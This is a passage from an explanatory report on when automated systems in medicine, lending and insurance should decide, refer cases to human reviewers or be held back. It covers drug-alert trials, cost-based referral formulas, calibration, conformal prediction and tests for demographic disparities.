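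Autonomous screening remains rare. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the first two systems accounted for less than 0.1 percent of US retinopathy screenings several years after approval. The manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed it. Both figures could be true if most of those clinics seldom use it.

### A stop that delayed treatment

While a patient without a retinal result needs another appointment, software that blocks a prescription may keep a patient from getting a drug they need that day. Software that only warns doctors avoids this risk but often achieves little. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, noted that earlier systems for preventing drug interactions had modest results because prescribers seldom responded to them.

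Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tried a much stronger measure in another randomized trial, also published in 2010. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. The team assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a "nearly hard stop" or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber.

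The new hard-stop alert blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around it by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by calling the pharmacist to bypass the ordering system. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the other group.

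The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None was harmed by the delay, according to Penn Medicine. The board had originally thought the alert was so obviously beneficial that denying it to the control group might be unethical.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have produced the desired response, so the hard stop prevented roughly 85 additional reorders. One treatment was delayed for every 21 reorders prevented. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 combinations would have caused serious bleeding, which can't be determined from a count of orders.

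The ten-minute measure also made the alert look better than it was. If a doctor gave up on a drug her patient urgently needed, the researchers would have counted that as a success. A hospital that evaluates a hard stop should therefore check whether the patients whose orders the stop blocks get suitable treatment in time.

After the trial, the two hospitals kept using pharmacists' calls for this combination. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A hard stop works best for orders that are almost never right. If legitimate exceptions are common, the hospital needs a pharmacist who can answer at once, or an emergency release that it reviews afterwards.

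### What doctors do with warnings

A Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat diseases has used all these levels of intervention on a large scale. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that its rule-based software flagged in 2024. The hospital assigned each type of problem to a level:

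| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The differences are large, but the level of intervention may not explain all of them. The hospital didn't assign levels at random, and it probably reserved the mandatory level for the clearest mistakes. The type of problem also mattered. Doctors withdrew or changed 68 percent of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency, but under 2 percent of those the software flagged because the drug might not suit the diagnosis. A wrong dose is easy to recognise and correct, whereas a doctor may have good reasons for choosing an unusual drug.

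At the warning level, the hospital also had pharmacists review doctors' reasons, but this safeguard was weak. When a pharmacist was online, she had 30 seconds to respond before the system issued the prescription anyway. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, and the time ran out on 295 of them. They disapproved 220, but a doctor could reject the disapproval by writing another reason. Doctors did so 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions were issued. Issuing an order when the reviewer doesn't respond avoids the delays in Strom's trial, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has reviewed the order.

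The quality of the rules mattered at least as much as the strength of the stop. Until April 2024, the software flagged as inappropriate two to four doses a month of a nasal spray given to children aged 3 to 11. Pharmacists revised the spray's dosing rule that month, and in May the software flagged 3,022 doses. Children's prescriptions had presumably contained the same doses before, but the software couldn't stop them without the right rule.

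Doctors override between 49 and 96 percent of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the healthcare system, according to figures cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. The paper also describes an academic medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75 percent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make dismissal a habit. Doctors may then also dismiss the few alerts that matter, which is the opposite of automation bias.

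Doctors who override many alerts may still be reading them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882, or 37 percent. They overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and 4 percent of the rest. They seem to have considered the patient's history, although having tolerated a drug once doesn't prove that the next course is safe. Override rates also ranged from 4 percent in emergency care to 57 percent in rheumatology, but the two departments have very different patients, with different needs for painkillers. A hospital that pushed every department to 4 percent might only deprive some patients of useful drugs.

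### Decide, defer or deviate

Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisations that place these kidneys offer each one to patients in an order set by national rules, and the kidney deteriorates while they look for someone to accept it. Offering it out of sequence can sometimes save it, but this bypasses patients with higher priority.

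Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system that recommends when to do this and when to leave the choice to a person. Two models used readable rules about the donor and the kidney to estimate the chance that someone among the first 100 patients on the list would accept the kidney. A rule could settle a case only if the uncertainty in its estimate was too small to change the recommended action. If neither model was certain enough, or if they gave opposite answers, the system deferred the kidney for individual review. In a test on past data, it deferred 1,393 of 21,574 kidneys (6.5 percent) and settled the rest.

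Surgeons may have refused good kidneys for outdated reasons, so even a confident prediction of what they used to accept can be bad advice. The researchers therefore had the 113 rules behind these recommendations compared with the medical literature. The audit classified 62 rules as "decide" (provisionally keep the rule's recommendation), 43 as "defer" (have a physician consider each kidney), and eight as "deviate" (consider the opposite action).

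One of the eight rules covered kidneys with a good overall quality score but very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. The rule recommended offering them out of sequence because patients early on the list had seldom received them. Recent studies suggest that such injuries do not necessarily shorten the life of a transplanted kidney, so the audit proposed keeping these kidneys in the normal sequence. However, those studies followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, and the ones they refused may have been worse.

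If the researchers followed all the audit's recommendations, 17,471 kidneys would remain eligible for automation and 4,103, or 19 percent, would need human review. That is nearly three times the share that the models deferred by themselves.

An AI agent based on GPT-6 chose most of the evidence and devised the sorting criteria, and no clinician did the sorting. The researchers present the audit only as a proof of concept. They sent the deferred kidneys to a more complex model instead of to people, so the study provides no evidence that human reviewers would have handled them better.

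The system may also have deferred the wrong kidneys. The more complex model correctly predicted whether a kidney would be accepted early for 70 percent of the deferred kidneys, but for only about 65 percent of the 3,060 kidneys that the system decided using a single model's prediction. By this measure, those 3,060 were harder to predict than the kidneys it deferred. A hospital could require both models to agree, but it would then have to review another 14 percent of kidneys.

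The benefit is also uncertain. The system flagged 1,920 of 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality for faster placement, but nobody knows how many patients would have accepted them or how well the transplants would have worked. The study's most practical idea is to have experts examine the rules before any of them can decide a case, because a group of physicians could study 113 rules carefully but not 21,574 individual files.

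### Software whose basis a clinician can check

US law treats some software that advises clinicians as a medical device and exempts the rest. The exemption depends partly on whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so avoid relying primarily on it, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA's current interpretation is in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026.

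Exempt software must meet four conditions. It can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, which rules out systems that read mammograms or retinal photographs. It must work with medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment. It must also let her review the basis for its recommendations.

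The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the patient facts relevant to the recommendation and flag missing or unexpected data. In the spinal fusion example, the software would flag that it had found no therapy notes, so that the reviewer could look for them.

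The FDA considers urgent decisions unsuitable for the exemption because a clinician probably won't have time for this review. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options also falls outside the exemption, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. But the FDA will still oversee software that predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours. National Law Review points out that many healthcare settings could count as time-critical, which leaves developers unsure where the limit is.

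Under the FDA's test, software must enable a clinician to check the basis of its recommendations, but the clinician does not have to do so. A developer can meet this condition by providing a clear explanation, even if doctors never read it. A hospital that wants someone to check the basis of each recommendation before acting on it has to require that itself.

The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that can be exempt. A hard stop, which blocks a doctor's order until someone else approves it, is less clearly exempt because it keeps the doctor from following her own judgment.

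## How is the line drawn between cases a model may decide and cases a person must see?

The sample policy for a bank with a cutoff of 640 holds proposed denials that score from 620 to 639 for review, but it doesn't explain why the range starts at 620. An institution can choose such a number by habit, by how many reviewers it has, or by comparing the costs of mistakes and reviews. With the last method, the bank would refer an application to a reviewer when the expected cost of the model's error is greater than the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's error. An institution can't use this calculation to replace legally required review, such as a clinician's approval of every medical-necessity denial, but it can use it to decide which other cases a person should review.

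### From Chow's rule to the current formula

C. K. Chow published the original rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). He was writing about pattern recognition systems that could either classify a case or "reject" it, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains his model, which assigns a cost to each mistake and each rejection. The system should reject a case when the expected cost of classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If a mistake costs $100 and a rejection $10, the system should reject any case in which its best answer has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

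Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for passing a case to a person, so it leaves out the chance that the person will also be wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include the reviewer's mistakes and allow different penalties for different mistakes. They state the assumptions of this approach unusually clearly, though they don't claim to have invented it.

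One study tested a referral rule on software that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. It treated missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the expert is never wrong, the software should refer a prediction of safe water when its chance of error exceeds 1 in 100, but a prediction of warm water only when it exceeds 1 in 3, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

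### The formula applied to a loan

Suppose that approving a borrower who defaults costs a bank $4,000, refusing one who would have repaid costs it $600 in lost profit, and a review costs $60. Let *p* be the applicant's probability of default. The two automatic decisions have these expected costs:

Approve: 4,000*p*

Refuse: 600(1 − *p*)

A bank without reviewers should approve when 4,000*p* < 600(1 − *p*). This simplifies to *p* < 600/4,600, or 13.0 percent.

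Now suppose a credit officer is right with probability *a*, whether or not the applicant would default. The expected cost of sending her the application is:

60 + (1 − *a*)[4,000*p* + 600(1 − *p*)] = 60 + (1 − *a*)(600 + 3,400*p*)

If she is right 80 percent of the time, this comes to 180 + 680*p*. For an applicant whom the model would approve, review is cheaper when:

4,000*p* > 180 + 680*p*, so *p* > 180/3,320 = 5.4 percent

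For an applicant whom the model would refuse, review is cheaper when:

600(1 − *p*) > 180 + 680*p*, so *p* < 420/1,280 = 32.8 percent

The review band therefore runs from 5.4 to 32.8 percent. If the officer is right only 60 percent of the time, a review costs 300 + 1,360*p*. The same steps then give limits of 300/2,640 and 300/1,960, which narrows the band to between 11.4 and 15.3 percent.

| Officer's accuracy | Review band (probability of default) |
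|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% to 90.0% |
| 90% | 3.3% to 51.1% |
| 80% | 5.4% to 32.8% |
| 60% | 11.4% to 15.3% |
| 55% | None |

With an officer who is right less than about 56 percent of the time, no application is worth reviewing at these costs.

The band covers approvals as well as denials, and review affects applicants very differently in the two cases. Take 100 applicants with a 10 percent probability of default. The model would approve them all, and the ten defaults would cost $40,000. The officer who is right 80 percent of the time would approve two of the ten defaulters and refuse 18 of the 90 good borrowers. Including the cost of the reviews, these errors would cost $24,800. The bank would save $15,200, but 18 people who would have repaid would lose loans the model would have approved.

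At a 20 percent probability of default, the model would refuse all 100 applicants, including 80 who would have repaid. The same officer would approve 64 of those 80, along with four applicants who would default, reducing the total cost from $48,000 to $31,600. A bank that wants review to protect applicants should therefore start with proposed denials, as the sample policy does.

The officer makes 20 mistakes per 100 applicants in both groups. In the first group, that is twice as many as the model makes, yet review still saves money because most of her mistakes are the cheaper kind. But Yu and colleagues show that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the referred cases. Their model was right on 93 percent of the days it referred. In simulations, a reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time reduced overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 percent,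 and one who was right 95 percent of the time raised it to 93.6 percent.

A bank therefore has to measure its officers' accuracy on referred files, which are likely to be harder than average. The referral may also affect how well people judge a case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

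### Poor calibration

The formula works only if *p* is accurate. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that about five of every 100 applicants with a predicted default probability of 5 percent default. An applicant with that prediction falls just below the review band, and the bank approves her automatically at an expected cost of $200. If her true probability is 25 percent, as in the FDIC's credit card example, the expected cost is $1,000 and an officer should have reviewed the file.

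*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. A lender can also recalibrate its model against recent repayments, but it has repayment data only for people it approved. To test its upper limit directly, it would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise turn down, which costs money.

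### Confident errors

Even a well-calibrated model can give a confident but wrong estimate for an individual. If someone else's debts are mistakenly listed in an applicant's credit file and raise her estimated probability of default from 4 to 40 percent, the estimate may be reasonable given what the file contains, but the bank refuses her without review.

A model can be wrongly confident about a whole class of cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) examined models that identify medical conditions from intensive care data. Letting the models refer cases they were uncertain about could make performance substantially worse, because they were often uncertain when right and confident when wrong, particularly about conditions that were rare in the data. Standard overall measures of accuracy did not reveal this.

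Referral can also help greatly and still leave many errors. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a system referred 27.7 percent of cases and was right on 84.4 percent of the rest, compared with 71.5 percent if it had decided every case. It referred about 861 of its wrong answers but let about 564 through. The more useful safety measure is how many serious mistakes remain among the cases that nobody reviews. *CURA* (2026) reports missed events per 1,000 hospital patients whom the model handles alone.

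*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a simple check to run before using a model's confidence to choose which cases it decides. Raising the confidence threshold steadily improves the accuracy of automatic decisions only if the model is no more accurate in any confidence range than it is above that range. For example, if a model is right 92 percent of the time when its confidence is between 80 and 90 percent, but only 88 percent of the time when its confidence is higher, raising the threshold from 80 to 90 percent makes automatic decisions less accurate. A bank can test this on past decisions whose outcomes it knows.

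### Changed populations

A model's confidence may be an unreliable sign of its accuracy for people unlike those in its data. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other monitoring stations, it was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days, depending on the station. Chow's rule, which refers cases when the model's confidence is low, referred only 8 to 36 percent of days, because the model was still confident on the rest.

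The researchers had added a check that flagged any day whose measurements were too far from the training data. It flagged every day at every station, so an expert would have had to review everything. That is safe if the experts are accurate and have time, but the check doesn't show which predictions are most likely to be wrong. It would also miss a change that leaves the measurements looking normal. A lender could face this in a recession, when applicants default more often than last year's applicants with the same incomes and credit histories.

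### Costs that fall on someone else

In the loan example, the $600 cost of refusing a good borrower includes only the bank's lost profit. The bank refuses applicants with a 35 percent probability of default without review, although nearly two in three of them would repay. If each good borrower it refuses also loses $1,400, perhaps by taking a more expensive loan elsewhere, the total cost of the mistake is $2,000. With the same officer, the review band then becomes 12.8 to 64.2 percent.

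An applicant at 40 percent would now get a review instead of an automatic refusal. One at 8 percent would get an automatic approval instead of a review, so the officer could no longer wrongly refuse her. The calculation still omits what a default costs the borrower, which would push some decisions back towards refusal.

Yu and colleagues let the user set the costs, so an institution can follow their formula and still ignore the people its decisions affect. The problem is more serious in health insurance, where a wrongful refusal saves the insurer money. If the insurer counts only its own costs, it may conclude that almost no denial is worth reviewing. This is a strong argument for settling by law, rather than by the insurer's own calculation, whether a clinician must review medical-necessity denials.

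### When there are too few reviewers

The formula may refer more cases than reviewers can handle. The bank should then rank applications by how much each review is expected to save and work down the list. These four applicants all fall within the band for an officer who is right 80 percent of the time:

| Probability of default | Model's decision | Cost without review | Cost with review | Saving |
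|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Approve | $320 | $234 | $86 |
| 13% | Approve | $520 | $268 | $252 |
| 20% | Refuse | $480 | $316 | $164 |
| 30% | Refuse | $420 | $384 | $36 |

If the officer has time to review two files, she should choose the applicants at 13 and 20 percent. Yu and colleagues prove that this ranking minimises expected cost, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before it. The bank should stop when another review would save nothing, even if the officer still has time.

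Under a ranking, whether a person sees an application depends on who else applied that day, and the bank has to hold applications until it can compare them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this. The institution chooses what share of cases to review, uses past cases to find the saving that only that share exceeds, and applies that figure as a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff is $150, the review band narrows to between 9.9 and 21.1 percent. The bank can apply this band to each application as it arrives, but on a busy day it will refer more files than the budget allows.

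The original formula also leaves out the effect of a backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of referral depend on how many cases are already waiting. If 1,000 applications arrive each day, 20 percent need review and each officer can read 25 a day, eight officers can just keep up on average. When arrivals vary, a queue will form that the officers have no spare time to clear.

Setting a limit on missed cases can also send reviewers too many cases. *SpatialUQ* (2026) tested thresholds on chest X-rays that were meant to miss no more than 5 percent of diseased images. With two models, meeting that target meant referring 96.4 and 97.7 percent of images, which saved almost no work. Capping the number of referrals instead limits the workload, but it doesn't guarantee how many errors will remain. With a third model, the researchers referred the 9.2 percent of images with the most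 uncertain predictions. This caught 20 percent of the model's failures, about twice as many as referring the same number of images at random.

### Learning what the reviewer is good at

The formula assumes the officer is equally accurate on every file. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time about self-employed applicants and 60 percent of the time about salaried ones. At the original costs, the band is 3.3 to 51.1 percent for the self-employed and 11.4 to 15.3 percent for the salaried. An applicant with an 8 percent probability of default should therefore go to her if self-employed but not if salaried. Different bands may also affect demographic groups unequally.

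In learned referral, which researchers call learning to defer, software is trained on examples of the reviewer's past judgments to choose which cases to refer. Training penalizes the system for its own mistakes on cases it decides and for the reviewer's mistakes on cases it refers. The system therefore learns to refer cases where the reviewer is likely to do better, which may not be the cases where the model is least certain.

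For some methods, researchers have proved that training on unlimited data will find a perfect rule if the system can represent one. The proofs don't cover a bank with a few thousand files, or a new officer whose strengths differ from those of the officer who supplied the examples.

Those examples are also expensive, because standard training requires every expert's answer on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that used fewer than 40 percent as many answers without losing accuracy. Once the system is in use, it receives reviewers' answers only on the cases it refers, so there may never be evidence that a reviewer would have caught its confident mistakes.

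Pugnana and colleagues identify a deeper limit of assigning each case to either a model or a person. Suppose a diagnosis depends on two facts, and the model has one while the doctor has the other. Either fact alone narrows four possible diagnoses to two, so the model and the doctor are each right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can do better than that, but combining both facts gives the right answer every time. The researchers therefore propose asking the expert for information and feeding it into a second model.

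In their test on about 4,400 chest X-rays, this method was no better than ordinary learned referral when the simulated expert gave only a yes-or-no judgment. It improved accuracy by up to about 5 percent when the second model received the share of physicians who had reported each condition. But the system consulted the expert on 90 percent of cases to get that gain, so it would save the expert little time.

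Learned referral also doesn't reliably beat Chow's rule. Yu and colleagues measured daily cost on the original river data, in units of one expert review. Chow's rule cost 0.416, an automatic rule with no reviewer cost 0.596, and two learned-referral methods cost 1.048 and 1.310. The researchers had adapted the learned methods to a fixed model, which may have worsened their results. Their own system, which estimated the chance of error from six kinds of signal, identified errors slightly better than Chow's rule but cost 0.567, because it referred 44 percent of days, compared with 31 percent under Chow's rule.

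### Referring cases with more than one plausible answer

Conformal prediction starts from an acceptable error rate instead of costs. The system gives a set of plausible answers for each case, and the institution refers the case to a person if the set doesn't contain exactly one answer.

Suppose a bank wants to recognise at least 90 percent of future defaulters as possible defaulters. It takes 99 past defaulters whose records it didn't use to build its model and finds the predicted probability of default that 90 of them met or exceeded, say 8 percent. It then treats default as plausible for any applicant at 8 percent or above. The bank does the same for borrowers who repaid and finds that nine in ten had a prediction of 30 percent or less, so it treats repayment as plausible up to 30 percent. The software approves applicants below 8 percent, refuses those above 30 percent, and refers those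 from 8 to 30 percent to a person because both outcomes are plausible.

The method guarantees that, on average, the software will automatically approve no more than 10 percent of future defaulters. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, since a poor one just produces a wider band. But past and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the statistics. This condition fails if a lender's records cover only people it approved, while its new applicants include many it would refuse.

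The guarantee limits the share of good borrowers who are automatically refused, but more than 10 percent of automatic refusals can still be wrong. If 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, the bank could automatically refuse 90 of the 900 good borrowers and stay within its 10 percent limit. If it also refused 60 of the defaulters, 90 of its 150 automatic refusals, or 60 percent, would be mistakes. The guarantee is also an average across applicants and doesn't apply to any particular one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that some applied papers wrongly describe it as a personal measure of uncertainty, and that the average can hide much worse results for some kinds of case.

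Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, show that a good average in credit can hide poor results for clients who default. They used records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, 22.1 percent of whom defaulted. The simplest form of conformal prediction, which sets one threshold for everyone, aimed to include the true answer for 90 percent of clients overall. It included "default" for only 57.7 percent of those who defaulted, and made up the difference by including the true answer more often for the larger group who repaid. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome, as in the bank example, raised the figure for defaulters to 90.3 percent.

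The improvement requires more reviews. The average referral rate rose from 12.5 to 38.3 percent across the 15 datasets that Singh and colleagues tested. They also claim cost savings, but they give two different average costs for the same comparison method, so their coverage results are more dependable than their cost results.

### Uncertain mammograms

The most encouraging recent result in health comes from the Dutch breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each examination. In 2025, Verboom and colleagues tested a rule under which software would decide alone when it was confident, either clearing the woman or recalling her for more tests. Two radiologists would read the rest. The data covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, according to the ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification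 for Mammography Reading*.

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would have needed to read 61.9 percent of examinations if software had decided the cases it was confident about, with cancer detection and recall similar to those of double reading. One version of this rule would have missed a single screen-detected cancer, which Healthcare in Europe shows. The patient was a 52-year-old woman whom the radiologists had recalled, but nobody would have looked at her mammogram under the rule because the software was confident.

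The researchers tested the rule on old examinations, so no woman's care depended on it. In RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Verboom said a prospective trial would be preferable and added, "We're not there yet." She told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably wouldn't carry over exactly to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

A much simpler rule did well on Norwegian data. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used 122,969 past examinations that software had scored from 1 to 10. Clearing every examination that scored 5 or less and sending the rest to two radiologists would have halved the radiologists' reading and lowered detection only from 0.61 to 0.60 percent of examinations, or about ten fewer cancers per 100,000. If radiologists had read only examinations that scored 10,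 detection would have fallen to 0.53 percent. The Dutch and Norwegian studies used different women and software, so their results don't show which rule is better, but a simple cutoff is clearly a credible alternative.

### A written rule or a learned one

A written rule is much easier to audit than a learned one. If the policy refers every application with a default probability from 5.4 to 32.8 percent, an auditor needs only the prediction and the referral record to check whether the bank followed it. For a learned rule, the auditor also needs the version of the referral software, the inputs it used, and its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy that day. With those records she can repeat the calculation, but she may still not learn why one applicant got a review and a similar one didn't.

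Finding the best learned rule can also be impractical. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) cites a proof that choosing the best simple model together with its best referral rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The paper focuses instead on setting two thresholds well, as the loan formula does.

A learned rule is worth its complexity if it clearly reduces costly mistakes when tested with real reviewers on recent cases it didn't train on. Even then, the bank may be able to put most of what the software has learned into a written policy. If the main finding is that officers judge self-employed applicants well, the policy can send a wider range of those applicants' scores to officers. The bank should record the costs and the officer accuracy behind each limit, and recalculate the limits when it updates the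 model, since the same score may then mean something different.

Neither kind of rule is likely to refer the applicant whose score of 600 comes from someone else's debts. To find people like her, the bank could also send officers a random sample of the refusals outside its band and have them check the underlying data before any letters go out.

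## Can a demographic disparity trigger review before decisions go out?

A lender or insurer can hold decisions back because of a demographic disparity. The disparity doesn't show which decisions are wrong, so the institution has to hold more than a single file while someone looks for the cause. It might hold a week's proposed denials, a new version of a model or a planned change to a cutoff.

Suppose a lender's model would approve 360 of 600 applicants from Group A and 168 of 400 from Group B, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. To raise the ratio to the lender's floor of 0.80, the lender would have to approve 192 applicants from Group B, 24 more than the model proposes. The ratio doesn't show which of the 232 Group B applicants the model would refuse, if any, deserve a loan. The lender could approve the 24 with the highest scores, but it would then be granting loans because of applicants'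 group, without having found any errors in the model's decisions.

### Looking for the cause

Some gaps disappear when analysts compare like with like. Suppose this lender offers a secured loan, which is easier to get, and an unsecured one:

| Product | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loan | 315 of 450 | 84 of 120 | 70% for both groups |
| Unsecured loan | 45 of 150 | 84 of 280 | 30% for both groups |
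| Total | 360 of 600 | 168 of 400 | 60% for A, 42% for B |

The model approves both groups at the same rate for each product, and the overall gap exists because most of Group B applied for the unsecured loan. The lender might ask whether its marketing steered Group B toward that loan, but the gap is no reason to change any denial in the batch.

In another batch, the cause might be a fault in the data. If a payroll feed records no income for people who are paid weekly, and more of them belong to Group B, the lender should correct the feed and rescore everyone affected. The cause might also be a factor in the model. Suppose Group B's average score is 18 points lower, and time at current address accounts for 11 of those points. If the model predicts default almost as well without that factor, the lender can remove it for all applicants. Fair lending specialists call the revised model a less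 discriminatory alternative.

Analysts have to do most of the work of investigating a disparity, because a credit officer reading files one at a time would see many applicants who had moved recently and would have no reason to think the scores were wrong.

A batch hold also has to end before the usual decision deadline, which is 30 days for a lender under Regulation B and three days for a WISeR company. The lender can release approvals immediately and hold only denials, but it should hold denials for both groups.

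Holding a model release or a cutoff change is easier, because the existing version can keep making decisions. Suppose a bank plans to raise its cutoff from 640 to 660. It can first apply both cutoffs to last quarter's applications. If two groups' approval rates are 60 and 52 percent at 640, but 50 and 39 percent at 660, the ratio between them would fall from 0.87 to 0.78. The bank can look for the cause before it makes the change. Keeping the old version is harmless only if that version is sound, so the bank still needs to check its weekly decisions.

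### How large a gap should count?

The best-known minimum for the adverse impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. The agencies generally treated a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders have also used the 80 percent figure, but it isn't a general legal limit for credit or health coverage.

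The ratio takes no account of chance. The two-proportion z-test does, by dividing the gap between two approval rates by the amount that such a gap would typically vary by chance:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' approval rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall approval rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the groups had the same chance of approval, a gap this large or larger would occur about 5 percent of the time.

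The ratio and the z-test can disagree, as these two invented lenders show:

| | Large lender | Small lender |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Group B approved | 208 of 400 (52%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| z | 0.08/0.02697 = 2.97 | 0.15/0.1211 = 1.24 |
| Below four-fifths? | No | Yes |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

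The large lender's gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the lender passes the four-fifths rule. The small lender fails the rule, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 22 percent of the time. If the small lender had approved one more applicant from Group B, its ratio would have been 0.83.

A trigger needs a size threshold as well as a significance threshold, because a very large lender would otherwise hold decisions over trivial gaps. With 200,000 applicants in each group, for example, approval rates of 60.0 and 59.5 percent give a z of 3.22, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.99. The significance threshold keeps a small lender from repeatedly stopping its letters because of one or two decisions.

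A minimum sample also matters because, when few people apply, a result that isn't significant is weak evidence that the groups have equal chances. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 60 and 48 percent, a ratio of exactly four-fifths, a lender needs about 270 applicants in each group. The small lender has only 20 from Group B, so it should combine several weeks of applications instead of recording a pass.

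Neither lender would hold its decisions under a policy that requires both a ratio below 0.80 and a significant gap. That is reasonable for the small lender but less so for the large one. If the large lender had approved Group B at Group A's rate, 32 more people would have received loans. Nothing about lending makes 0.80 the natural choice, and a floor of 0.90 would catch this gap, though it would also lead to more holds.

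The size of a disparity also depends on whether it is measured in approvals or denials. An insurer that approves 95 percent of requests from one group and 90 percent from another has a reassuring approval ratio of about 0.95, but it denies the second group's requests twice as often. Where most requests are approved, an insurer should compare denial rates too.

### The cost of testing every week

A 5 percent false alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to each test. If a lender with no real disparity runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

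1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93, or 93 percent

An organization that uses demographic disparities to trigger review should expect two or three false alarms a year, and more if it compares several groups. Setting a minimum size for the disparity would remove some of them. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may stop taking them seriously, much as doctors do with drug warnings.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent among the 52 tests, which raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.30. This keeps the chance of a false alarm during the year at or below 5 percent. But the large lender's gap, with a z of 2.97, would no longer count as significant.

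A sequential test is usually a better remedy, because it accumulates evidence from week to week instead of starting again. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the approach in the 1940s. In a simple version, the lender pairs applicants in order of arrival, one from each group, and ignores pairs in which it approved both or refused both. If the groups have equal chances, each group's applicant should be the approved one in half of the remaining pairs. If the true approval rates are 60 and 52 percent, Group A's applicant will be the approved one in about 58 percent of them:

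(0.60 × 0.48) / (0.60 × 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.40) = 0.58

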